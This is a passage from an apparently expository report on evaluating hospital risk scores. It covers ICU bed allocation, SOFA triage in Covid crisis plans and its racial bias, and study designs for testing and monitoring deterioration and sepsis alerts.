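Neither target includes how a refused patient would have fared with a bed. For each referral, staff could at least record the time, the number of free beds, the decision and its reason, and what happened to the patient over the next few days. A hospital testing a tool could then compare the tool's results in quiet and busy periods. If high scores lead to transfer on quiet days but not on busy ones, and refused patients with high scores mostly recover on the ward, the tool predicts admissions better than it predicts need.

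### Learning from bed shortages

It would be unethical to give out intensive-care beds at random, so researchers have looked for near-random variation in who already gets one. Whether the unit is full is a good source of such variation. If two similar patients reach the emergency department a week apart and the unit is full for only one of them, the resulting difference in their treatment has little to do with how ill they are.

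An invented example shows the calculation. Out of 1,000 patients who arrive when the unit has space, 120 get a bed and 100 later return to hospital. Of 1,000 similar patients who arrive when it is full, 60 get a bed and 106 return. Sixty fewer beds went with six more readmissions, so each bed prevented about 0.1 of a readmission:

$$\text{Effect of a bed}=\frac{100-106}{120-60}=-0.1$$

Economists call the fullness of the unit an instrumental variable. It has to affect who gets a bed, and it must be connected with patients' outcomes only through the bed.

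Kim and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this method to 70,133 patients admitted through the hospitals' emergency departments. They found no link between how full the unit was and how ill arriving patients were, judged by their blood tests. A crowded hospital might also harm patients directly, so they adjusted for how full each patient's wards were during the stay. A separate analysis that allowed for longer waits in the emergency department gave similar results.

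In an ordinary comparison that adjusted for recorded illness, patients who went to intensive care stayed in hospital longer and were more likely to die or be readmitted. Doctors had chosen them partly for signs of illness that were not in the data, such as confusion. Using the instrumental variable reversed some of these findings. An intensive-care bed now shortened the hospital stay by 33%, or about 1.2 nights. It also cut later transfers from a ward to intensive care by 77% and readmissions to hospital by 32%, although the evidence on readmissions was weak.

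The study found no effect on deaths, but its method can only measure the effect on borderline patients, whose admission depends on how busy the unit is. Doctors told the researchers that a patient in great danger whom intensive care could clearly help would get a bed however full the unit was, so intensive care may still save those patients. A ranking tool is most likely to change the treatment of borderline patients, so the result is relevant to such tools. However, the margin of error was wide, and the data are from 2008 and 2009.

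Full intensive-care units are common enough for other hospitals to try this. *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient Outcomes*, a later analysis of the same admissions, found that a third of patients arrived when more than 90% of intensive-care beds were occupied. But a single hospital would probably need several years of records, because crowding affects whether a patient gets a bed in only a small share of cases.

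Kim and colleagues then used their estimates to simulate different admission rules for a hospital with 21 intensive-care beds. The best rule based only on recorded data saved about $1.9 million a year compared with the doctors' existing practice, roughly five times the benefit of adding a bed. But it did worse than the doctors on some outcomes. A rule that also used what doctors noticed but did not record brought more than three times the benefit. This is a reason to let the intensivist overrule a tool, although the result comes from a simulation and no doctor in the study worked with such a tool.

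### Ranking patients by SOFA in a crisis

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US states wrote or revised plans for rationing beds and ventilators, known as crisis standards of care. These plans generally replaced first come, first served with priority for the patients most likely to survive, and many used SOFA to estimate who those were. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points for problems in each of six organ systems, so the total runs from 0 to 24. Patients with lower totals had higher priority.

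The plans set different cut-offs. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three widely copied systems. A patient with a SOFA score of 7 would have had top priority under the New York and Maryland systems but only second priority under Pennsylvania's.

Ranking patients by their chance of survival with treatment is the same as ranking them by benefit only if all of them would die without it. That is nearly true of patients who cannot breathe without a ventilator. It is much less true of patients being considered for an intensive-care bed, since someone with a SOFA score of 2 may do well on an ordinary ward. A plan that gives such patients top priority needs another rule to exclude those who don't need the bed. The plans required patients to meet the usual criteria for intensive care before they were ranked.

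SOFA is also a mediocre predictor of death. In *Equitably allocating resources during crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) tested it on 113,158 patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.68. LAPS2, a score based on laboratory tests and other measurements, reached 0.76.

SOFA did no better in Covid-19. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,648 Covid-19 patients in the Yale hospitals and found an AUROC of 0.68 for SOFA and 0.80 for age alone. In 75,601 intensive-care patients from before the pandemic, SOFA did better than age, with 0.74 against 0.63. Many plans treated a SOFA of 6 or more as a sign of poor survival, yet two-thirds of the Yale patients at or above that level survived. *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, a small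 study of 320 patients at Henry Ford Hospital, found an AUROC of 0.88. Because the results vary between groups of patients, a state writing a plan for the next epidemic cannot know in advance how well SOFA will predict deaths.

### Did SOFA overstate the risk for Black patients?

Ashana and colleagues found that SOFA predicted too many deaths among Black patients and too few among white patients. In their simulation, this error wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest-priority group. One likely reason is that SOFA measures kidney function using creatinine, a waste product. Black patients have higher creatinine levels on average than white patients with equally healthy kidneys, and leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error.

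Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 hospitals. In Pennsylvania's top priority group, Black patients had 35% lower odds of death than white patients in the same hospital. The study's summary figure, 2% lower odds of death for Black patients at the same SOFA score, makes the difference look negligible, but it comes from an interaction term in a regression and is harder to interpret than the results by priority group.

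The researchers estimated that in a severe shortage, Pennsylvania's system would have wrongly denied top priority in up to 15.6% of Black patients' stays. They raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, which made the death rate among top-priority patients the same for both races. This method compares averages for whole groups, but moving a cut-off affects the patients whose scores are close to it. Subtracting the study's counts for one system from its counts for another gives death rates for narrower ranges of scores, unadjusted for hospital.

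| SOFA | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 6–7 | 11.1% | 9.4% |
| 8 | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| 9–11 | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| 12 or more | 50.1% | 47.7% |

At SOFA scores of 6 or 7, just above Pennsylvania's cut-off, Black patients died less often than white patients with the same scores. But the gap is equivalent to only about half a point, so moving the cut-off by two points would probably overcorrect. Between 9 and 11 points, Black patients died more often, though this difference may be due to chance. The bias is real in these data, but the 15.6% figure looks too high.

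*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) found no significant link between race and priority among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. As Miller and colleagues point out, that study did not compare survival within each priority group. Patients of different races can have the same scores but different risks of death. Sherak and colleagues did compare survival in the Yale Covid-19 patients, and found no significant difference between Black and white patients at SOFA scores of 3 and above.

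Replacing SOFA with another severity score may not solve the problem. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* describes a study of 166,751 intensive-care patients in which SOFA and two other common scores predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. A hospital should check calibration by race for whichever score it uses, particularly near the cut-off.

### The case for an explicit rule

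In April and May 2020, staff at six hospitals around Boston gave intensive-care patients priority scores in case ventilators ran out, which they never did. The scores combined SOFA with chronic illness or, later, life expectancy. Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022) analysed the scores of 498 patients in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*. The lowest priority group included 15.2% of Black patients and 8.1% of other patients.

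Unlike in the studies of SOFA alone, the score predicted death about equally well for Black and white patients. The more likely explanation is that the Black patients were sicker, since 72% had Covid-19, compared with 32% of white patients. The result rests on only 12 Black patients in the lowest group, but it points to a problem that better calibration cannot fix. If poverty and discrimination make some people sicker before they reach hospital, an accurate score will give them lower priority for a bed.

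The researchers then modelled what would have happened to the 244 patients on ventilators if the hospitals had run short, assuming that anyone without a ventilator would die. With 30 ventilators too few, using the score would have caused eight extra deaths, because eight of the patients who lost their ventilators had in fact survived. A lottery would have caused 23. That figure looks a little high, since the study's lottery result for a larger shortage implies about 19, but even 19 is worse than the score's result. With 140 too few, the score would have caused 76 extra deaths and the lottery 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The score was good at identifying the few patients who were very likely to die, but much less useful for choosing among the rest.

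The lottery brought no clear benefit to any racial group either. This is the best empirical argument for keeping some kind of score. Outsiders can also test an explicit rule. Researchers found SOFA's bias because states had published their cut-offs. If each intensivist had decided privately, the same bias or a worse one could have gone unnoticed.

Some proposals keep the score but limit its effect. A hospital could reserve a share of beds for people from disadvantaged areas and use the score only to rank patients within each group, or it could use a measure of social disadvantage to break ties. Both require a judgement about fairness that a more accurate score would not settle. A state should make that judgement openly, before a crisis, and then check who would get the beds.

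### Civil-rights complaints against state plans

The legal challenges to these plans were mainly about disability and age. In *Civil Rights and COVID-19*, the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services explains that anti-discrimination laws still apply in a disaster. These laws include Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibit disability discrimination in health programmes that the department funds.

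Alabama removed its ventilator guidelines and reached a settlement with the office on 8 April 2020. The office then settled with Pennsylvania on 16 April, Tennessee on 26 June and Utah on 20 August, after each state had revised its plan. Disability groups had complained that Tennessee's plan would disqualify people with advanced neuromuscular disease, among others, according to HealthLeaders (2020). The office closed that case without finding the state liable. Utah's plan had excluded some disabled people from treatments such as ventilators and given others lower priority, according to the Center for Public Representation's *Resolution of Federal Complaint Filed by CPR and Partners Sets National Precedent*. The centre helped to bring the complaint against Utah's plan, so this is one side's account. Arizona's settlement in May 2021 was the tenth over disability discrimination in the pandemic,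 according to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona Amends Virus Care Standards to Protect Disabled Patients* (2021).

Advocates also objected to SOFA itself. JD Supra's *Question to Ask for Next Coronavirus* describes their concern that it can count against disabled people who are otherwise healthy and likely to survive. SOFA includes a coma scale that gives points for speech, so a patient who has never been able to speak may score as though an acute illness had damaged the brain. A triage officer can avoid this error by comparing a patient's current condition with their usual one, but software that reads only the latest values cannot.

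These were agreements with a regulator, so they did not produce a court ruling on whether a state may use SOFA. Age may be the most accurate predictor of death in Covid-19, since it did better than SOFA at Yale, but a hospital can't simply put it into its formula. A provider that receives federal money has to justify any use of age, so the Office for Civil Rights considers it inappropriate to say in general terms that providers may use it.

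### Deciding who can leave

When a new patient needs a bed in a full unit, doctors may move another patient out earlier than planned. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Kc and Terwiesch, which found that a crowded unit discharged heart surgery patients sooner, and that these patients returned to intensive care more often. In their own data, Kim and colleagues found that crowding shortened intensive-care stays by 12% for patients who had planned surgery, but had no detectable effect on those who came through the emergency department. A discharge tool may therefore need separate tests for surgical and emergency patients.

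Chan, Farias, Bambos and Escobar studied which patient a full unit should move out. Their rule takes into account each patient's chance of having to come back and how long the second stay would last. If one patient has a 10% chance of returning for ten days and another has a 15% chance of returning for four, the first is expected to use 1.0 more bed-days and the second 0.6. The rule would therefore move the second patient, even though she is more likely to return. This frees more beds for others but puts more of the risk on her, so the researchers looked at deaths as well as readmissions.

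They simulated the unobserved outcomes, using a model of readmission risk to estimate what would have happened if patients who stayed had been discharged. This method can compare many rules without endangering anyone, but the results depend on the model being right about patients whom doctors had thought too ill to leave.

Pacmed Critical has a similar limitation. It estimates a patient's risk of dying or returning to intensive care within a week of discharge, and the intensivist decides how to use the estimate. Its developers built it on records from Amsterdam. At a second Dutch hospital, in Leiden, they had to retrain and recalibrate it on local patients before it performed well, so a third hospital should expect the same. Even then, its predictions can be tested only on patients who left intensive care, most of whom a doctor had judged ready. Such a test provides little evidence about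 what would happen if doctors relied on the software to discharge patients they would otherwise have kept.

The doctor also needs to know how much a longer stay would lower a patient's risk, which today's predicted risk doesn't show. Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of returning whether he leaves today or in two days, while another's risk would fall from 8% to 2% if she stayed two more days. A tool that ranks them by today's risk would keep him, although only she would benefit from staying. Before buying a discharge tool, a hospital should ask for its AUROC and for results from units that have used it, including deaths, returns to intensive care and length of stay.

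### Forecasting how many beds

Forecasts avoid part of this difficulty because they don't have to determine who should get a bed. Software at University College London Hospitals, for example, adds up each emergency patient's chance of needing admission and gives bed managers the likely number of admissions. It covers hospital beds in general, but the same method works for intensive care.

Planning requires the range of likely outcomes as well as the average. In the earlier example of sixteen patients who each have a 25% chance of leaving by tomorrow, the manager can expect four free beds on average. If the patients leave independently of one another, the chance of at least three free beds is 80%, and the chance of no more than one is 6%. A manager who schedules four major operations based on the average will often have to cancel at least one. In practice, patients' departures are linked,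 because nobody can leave when the wards are full, and this makes the number of free beds more uncertain.

The hospital should check whether these probabilities are well calibrated, as it would for a risk score. It should check busy periods separately, because a wrong forecast does the most harm then.

Past admissions understate demand, however. If five patients need intensive care and only three beds are free, the hospital records three admissions. A model trained on such records will underestimate demand on the days when the unit is too small, and a manager who relies on it may conclude that the unit needs no more beds. The hospital should train the model on referrals, including the ones it refused, and count patients who waited in the emergency department or went to another hospital. It should treat records of departures with similar care, because some patients left only when somebody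 else needed the bed.

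## Testing whether alerts help patients

Alerts from a validated score with a sensible threshold can still fail to help patients. An alert prevents a death only if it concerns a patient staff weren't already worried about, reaches somebody who can act, and leads to a treatment that works and would otherwise have come too late. Suppose a score flags 40 deteriorating patients in a month, and staff already know about 20 of them. Somebody reaches 15 of the other 20 in time and changes the treatment of eight, which saves two lives. At the same rates, a better model that flagged 44 deteriorating patients would save 2.2 lives. Keeping the old model but reaching all 20 patients staff had overlooked would save about 2.7.

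A more accurate score may also identify very few extra patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a Danish study of about two million hospital encounters. A machine-learning score for predicting death within 24 hours correctly identified at most 1.9 more patients per 10,000 than NEWS. Among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, the gain was 78 per 10,000, but staff are probably watching most of those patients already.

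Several alert systems used in hospitals have made no difference to deaths. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) describes two of them. Kollef and colleagues ran a randomised trial of alerts sent to a rapid response team and found shorter hospital stays, but no change in intensive-care admissions or deaths. Bedoya and colleagues studied an automated version of NEWS and also found no change in intensive-care admissions or deaths. Clinicians there complained of too many alerts, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. A Cochrane review of early warning scores combined with rapid response systems found no consistent benefit to patients, according to *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

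### Silent running

Silent running should come first, because it exposes faults while nobody depends on the scores. In the SCREEN trial of sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia, all 45 wards ran the alert silently for two months before the first five switched it on, according to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*. Besides checking the model's inputs against patients' charts and counting the alerts in each shift, a hospital should use this period to:

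- find out why any score is late or missing
- note when staff first acted on each flagged patient, to see how many alerts would have been news to them
- send test messages to the people who will receive the alerts, including at night and at weekends
- record deaths, transfers and time to treatment among flagged patients, as a baseline for later tests.

The hospital should decide in advance when to stop testing. About 100 events are enough to estimate sensitivity to within roughly 10 percentage points. A hospital that admits 50 ward patients a day, 4.6% of whom die on the ward or move to intensive care, would reach 100 in about six weeks. Checking sensitivity in small groups of patients takes longer. If the hospital fixes a fault or changes the threshold, it should start counting again. Seemingly minor technical changes matter too. When Kaiser Permanente moved its score to different servers,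 the threshold that nurses used appeared to change, although the underlying risk was the same.

Staff also need a rule for what to do when a silent score is very high and the patient seems to have been overlooked. Ignoring such a patient would be hard to justify, but the hospital should record any intervention, because the score has then affected care. Apart from such cases, running the alert silently shows only how well it would have predicted events. To find out whether the alert helps patients, the hospital has to switch it on and compare patients who have it with patients who don't.

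### Before-and-after comparison

The easiest way to test an alert is to compare patients treated before it went live with patients treated afterwards. The main weakness of this method is that hospitals also change for other reasons. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of 292 Australian hospitals in which deaths were already falling before the hospitals introduced rapid response teams, and kept falling afterwards. Anyone relying on a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the teams with the whole fall.

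Hospitals also tend to introduce an alert together with training, new staff or a new response team. In *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team*, deaths fell from 15.5 to 13.7 per 1,000 discharges after a hospital set up a team without a predictive algorithm. A hospital that introduced both at once and saw the same fall could not tell which had caused it.

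In a 2024 study of COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model, researchers at the University of California San Diego compared patients with sepsis in two emergency departments during the 705 days before the alert was introduced and the 145 days after. The study included 6,217 patients. After adjusting for earlier trends and differences between patients, the researchers estimated that the alert reduced the in-hospital death rate by 1.9 percentage points. But a sepsis alert may lead doctors to look for sepsis more often and diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate among patients with sepsis even if no lives were saved. With only five months of data after the alert was introduced, its effect is also hard to separate from that of a mild winter.

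### The Epic Deterioration Index in 11 New Jersey hospitals

Nahass and colleagues published a much larger before-and-after study in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health first tried the Epic Deterioration Index at its academic medical centre and then extended it to its ten other hospitals, Becker's Hospital Review reports. When a patient's score reached 60, the system sent a message straight to the phones of the rapid response team. According to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, the system sent no message if the patient was already receiving intensive or comfort care, or had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

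Among the study's 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. Rapid response teams attended 37.5% of these patients' hospital stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Pennic calls this an 18% reduction in mortality, which overstates the effect because 18% is the reduction in the odds of death, not the risk. An odds ratio of 0.82 would lower a 23.1% risk of death to about 19.8%, a relative reduction of 14%. Unadjusted mortality fell further, to 18.6%, probably in part because patients in the later period were less sick.

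A more serious difficulty is that the score determines who counts as high-risk. Suppose that before the rollout 1,000 patients reach a score of 60 and 231 die. Afterwards, nurses take observations more often because they know the score matters. They catch brief abnormal readings in another 290 patients, who also reach 60, and nine of them die. If 231 of the other 1,000 die as before, the death rate among high-risk patients falls from 23.1% to 18.6% (240 of 1,290). This is the same drop as in New Jersey, but the alert has saved nobody. Adjusting for risk removes this error only if it captures how much healthier the extra patients were.

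One useful check in the study is the group of patients who scored 55 to 59, just too low to trigger a message. Their adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.99. If care had improved throughout the hospitals, or if all scores had drifted upwards, deaths in this group should have fallen too. This makes it more likely that the alerts had a real effect, but it does not rule out changes that mainly affect the sickest patients. For example, if hospitals began moving dying patients to hospices sooner, deaths in hospital would fall far more among patients above 60 than among those at 55 to 59. Counting all deaths within 30 days, wherever they happened, would deal with this problem. The messages might also have drawn staff away from the lower group, cancelling out a general improvement there.

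The effect is also surprisingly large. The share of stays with a team visit rose by 12 percentage points, while the adjusted risk of death fell by about 3 percentage points. If the extra visits produced the whole benefit, they prevented roughly one death for every four additional patients seen, which would be extraordinary for a rapid response team. Some teams may have helped without recording a formal visit, but at least part of the fall in risk probably has another cause. The index's warnings can also come late at high thresholds, and Edelson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting deterioration criteria.

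Pennic takes the steady number of intensive-care transfers as proof that early visits prevented patients from getting worse. It could equally mean that many of the extra visits were to patients who would never have needed intensive care, or that the units were full. The study provides good evidence that a hospital can get rapid response teams to more patients without a surge in demand for intensive-care beds, and encouraging but much weaker evidence on deaths.

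### Comparing prompt and slow responses

Some studies compare patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts staff did not act on. In the 2022 study of TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, researchers examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours.

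Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so it measures the association between a prompt response and patients' outcomes rather than the effect of having TREWS. Doctors may confirm an alert quickly when the patient has a high fever and an obvious infection, and slowly when the symptoms are vague and the outlook is worse. They may also respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients get better care in other ways. The researchers adjusted for how ill patients were, but they could not adjust for everything a doctor saw at the bedside.

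*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study, has the same weakness. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours, and the rest formed the "usual care" group. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second, only about 46 arrests in total. Timing can also distort this kind of comparison, because a patient whose heart stops 20 minutes after the alert, before staff have had time to respond, may be counted in the usual-care group.

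### Patients just above and just below the threshold

A threshold offers a better comparison. If an alert goes out at a score of 65, a patient whose score peaks at 65.1 triggers one and a patient who peaks at 64.9 does not, although the two are almost equally ill. Researchers plot the rate of bad outcomes against the score, fit a line on each side of the threshold, and measure the gap between the lines where they meet it:

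$$\text{Effect}=\lim_{s\downarrow 65}E[Y\mid s]-\lim_{s\uparrow 65}E[Y\mid s]$$

Here $s$ is the score, and $Y$ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not. This is called a regression discontinuity design.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) tested the Epic index in four medical units at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, the system messaged the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet briefly and go through a checklist of possible causes. They did not have to take any particular action.

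Of 9,938 patients, 963 had a highest score within seven points of the threshold of 65. The alert reduced the share who had a rapid response call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Patients' age and other illnesses did not change abruptly at the threshold. The researchers repeated the analysis on patients whose scores were calculated without sending alerts, and found no significant gap at the threshold. This strongly supports the method, because a flaw in how they grouped patients by score should have produced a gap there too.

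The estimate is still fragile. Its confidence interval included zero when the researchers added patients who scored more than nine points from the threshold. The method also provides little evidence about patients who scored 40 or 90. Staff might already know that a patient at 90 is in danger, and a patient at 40 might never have needed help.

At Stanford, fewer rapid response calls counted as a success, while in New Jersey more calls counted as a sign that the alerts were working. If a nurse and doctor meet over an alert and resolve the problem without a call, the Stanford outcome improves even if the patient is no better off than with one. The estimated effect on deaths at Stanford was a fall of 0.4 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6. The Stanford study was too small to detect a fall in deaths like the one in New Jersey, so the two studies don't contradict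 each other.

RWJBarnabas could run the same analysis at its own threshold of 60, using scores it probably already stores. The design suits a score like Epic's better than one like NEWS2, because nobody can easily manipulate a score calculated from 31 measurements. A nurse who wants to trigger or avoid an urgent review can change a NEWS2 total by rounding the breathing rate.

### Staggered rollout

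Researchers can also compare wards that have the alert with wards that don't during the same months. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York did this with 2,740 patients in four units, sending alerts in some and suppressing them in others. According to Medical Xpress' *AI can help doctors make better decisions and save lives*, patients in the alert group were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and less likely to die within 30 days. But the hospital did not assign patients at random, and with only four units, one good team of nurses could change the results considerably. The pandemic also ended the study early.

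A staggered rollout does this on a larger scale, and every hospital eventually gets the alert. Kaiser Permanente introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals in northern California between August 2016 and early 2019. The system sends an alert when a patient's risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours is 8% or more, which produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Ward staff never see the score. Remote nurses check the patient's record and phone the hospital's rapid response nurse if the alert seems justified. That nurse examines the patient and contacts the doctor, who may arrange treatment, a move to intensive care or palliative care.

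Escobar and colleagues compared 15,487 hospitalisations in which patients reached the threshold after the programme started with 28,462 in which they reached it before. The 30-day death rate was 15.8% with the programme and 20.4% without it, and the relative risk after adjustment was 0.84. The unadjusted death rate fell at all 19 hospitals. Deaths did not clearly change among patients who never reached the threshold, so the programme doesn't seem to have helped flagged patients by taking care away from everyone else.

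Kaiser randomised the order in which hospitals started the programme for only the first three, and decided the rest of the order for practical reasons. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the rollout, when no hospital had the programme. The researchers adjusted for changes over time and for permanent differences between hospitals, but not for other improvements in a hospital's care that began at the same time as its alerts. About three-quarters of the patients in the alert group came from the first six hospitals, so the result depends heavily on what happened there.

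A smaller problem is that the researchers counted patients with incomplete follow-up as survivors. If follow-up ended with the study, this favoured the alerts, because every hospital had them by the final month. But it could have affected only about one in fifteen patients in the alert group, so it cannot explain much of the difference.

The researchers could not find out how the programme saved lives. Treatments and measurements of vital signs hardly differed between the two groups. Patients with alerts were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, but that does not explain why fewer of them died. Escobar and colleagues accept that a broader change in the hospitals' culture could be responsible. A hospital that buys a similar score without the remote nurses and dedicated response team cannot assume it will get Kaiser's result.

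### Randomised trials

Randomisation prevents the results from being skewed by better hospitals or keener staff getting the alerts first. Most trials randomise whole wards because it is hard to show a nurse alerts for one patient and hide them for the next. SCREEN, run by Arabi and colleagues, also staggered the rollout, randomly choosing which wards would switch on their alerts in each period. The alert used a simple rule instead of machine learning. It appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state.

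The trial covered 60,055 patients in five hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. According to Critical Care Reviews, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days with alerts and 3.1% without them, yet the adjusted relative risk was 0.85, a significant reduction. An invented example shows how both results can be right.

| | Patients without alerts | Deaths | Patients with alerts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
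| First half of trial | 8,000 | 240 (3.0%) | 2,000 | 50 (2.5%) |
| Second half of trial | 2,000 | 84 (4.2%) | 8,000 | 280 (3.5%) |
| Whole trial | 10,000 | 324 (3.2%) | 10,000 | 330 (3.3%) |

In each half of the SCREEN trial, patients with alerts died less often than those without, but most patients with alerts arrived in the second half, when death rates were higher. Alerts became more common as the pandemic went on, and Covid-19 was present at admission in 11.8% of patients with alerts and 5.2% of those without. The analysis therefore had to adjust for time, so the estimated reduction in deaths depends on how well a statistical model separates the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic. The trial also excluded data from wards that hospitals had turned into intensive-care units.

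The changes in treatment were modest. Only 14.2% of flagged patients in the alert group had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10.3% in the silent group. The share given early intravenous fluids was 14.4%, compared with 6.8% in the silent group, a difference of about 330 patients. The trial's estimate of one death avoided for every 206 patients screened implies about 140 fewer deaths. More patients in the alert group also had blood cultures and new antibiotics, but that reduction in deaths is still very large for such limited changes in care.

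SCREEN also found possible harms. After adjustment, patients with alerts had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment, and 30% higher odds of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. However, they had fewer infections with drug-resistant bacteria. The pandemic could have distorted these results too, but readers who accept the model's estimate for deaths should take its estimates for harms equally seriously. A hospital that introduces sepsis alerts should monitor antibiotic use, kidney failure and bowel infections from the start.

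*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit from CONCERN, which uses machine learning to analyse nurses' records, including signs of concern such as extra observations. The US trial randomised 74 units in two health systems. Among roughly 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in hospital in units with CONCERN and 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death was still about 36% lower with CONCERN.

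CONCERN's result depends less on adjusting for time than SCREEN's does, because its units did not get the system through a gradual rollout. But staff knew whether their unit had the system, and 74 units are few enough for chance differences between them to matter. The 36% reduction is also more than twice the estimates from Kaiser and SCREEN. If that figure is right, the system would be one of the most effective safety measures a hospital could buy, which is a good reason to repeat the trial elsewhere before relying on it.

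Alerts based on other kinds of data have also worked in randomised trials. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of 39 doctors and 15,965 patients, in which software read heart tracings and warned doctors about patients at high risk of death. In the alert group, 3.6% of patients died within 90 days, a significantly lower rate than in the control group.

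### Choosing a test

| Study | Design | Size | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nahass and colleagues, Epic index | Before and after, 11 hospitals | 23,132 high-risk patients | Hospital deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%; adjusted odds ratio 0.82 | The score determines who is counted |
| COMPOSER | Before and after, two emergency departments | 6,217 patients with sepsis | Hospital deaths fell by 1.9 points | Short follow-up; alerts may add milder cases |
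| TREWS | Prompt confirmation against slow or none | 6,877 patients with sepsis | Deaths 3.3 points lower with prompt confirmation | Prompt responses may reflect easier cases or better staffing |
| Gallo and colleagues, Epic index | Just above and below the threshold | 963 patients near the threshold | Escalations fell by 10.4 points; no detectable change in deaths | Small, and limited to scores near 65 |
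| Mount Sinai | Units with and without alerts, not randomised | 2,740 patients | Fewer deaths within 30 days | Few units; stopped early |
| Escobar and colleagues, Kaiser | Staggered rollout, 19 hospitals | 43,949 hospitalisations reaching the threshold | Adjusted relative risk of death 0.84 | Other improvements may have coincided with the alerts |
| SCREEN | Randomised staggered rollout, five hospitals | 60,055 patients | Adjusted relative risk of death 0.85; crude rates almost equal | Depends on adjustment for the pandemic |
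| Rossetti and colleagues, CONCERN | Randomised units, two health systems | About 60,000 admissions | Hospital deaths 0.55% against 0.95% | Staff knew which units had the system |

Few hospitals can measure an effect on deaths by themselves. SCREEN's designers calculated that they needed 65,250 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from about 3.1% to 2.5%. A hospital with 50 ward admissions a day would take about three and a half years to admit that many. It could join other hospitals in a trial, or use the threshold method once enough patients have scored close to the cut-off.

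A hospital that already plans to introduce alerts one ward at a time can choose the order at random with almost no extra effort. The hospital should count deaths within 30 days among everyone admitted to those wards, whatever their scores, so that the group being compared doesn't depend on who gets flagged. It should also measure how long flagged patients wait for a review and whether their treatment changes. If neither improves within a few months, the alert is unlikely to be saving lives, and the hospital doesn't need a large trial to justify changing it or switching it off.

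## Finding errors after a system goes live

A hospital still has to watch for faults after it has tested an alert and decided to keep it, because software can go on producing scores after something has gone wrong. Suppose the laboratory renames its lactate test. The model stops finding lactate results, treats the test as not done, and gives septic patients lower scores than before. The ward gets fewer alerts, but no error message appears.

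Some errors are much easier to notice than others. Staff see false alerts because they have to answer them, but a patient the model missed does not appear in the alert log at all. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*, which summarises a 2025 advisory on monitoring AI, suggests using a tool's level of risk to decide how often to check it. For a score that sends nurses to patients, a reasonable schedule would be:

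| Error | Who notices it | Check | How often | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts | Staff who answer them | Count alerts per 100 patients on each ward, and the share followed by an event or urgent treatment | Weekly | Lead rapid response nurse |
| Missed patients | Nobody who reads only the alert log | Read the records of patients who deteriorated without an alert | Monthly | Doctor responsible for the score |
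| Broken data feed | Often nobody | Compare missing and late inputs with their usual rates | Daily, by computer | Information technology (IT) team |
| Drift | Nobody at first | Measure calibration, missed patients and results by subgroup | Every three months, and after any change to the record system | Hospital analyst |
| Undelivered alerts | Nobody, unless someone expects an alert | Match alerts sent with alerts received, and send a test alert | Daily | Nurse manager and IT team |

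### Patients who deteriorated without an alert

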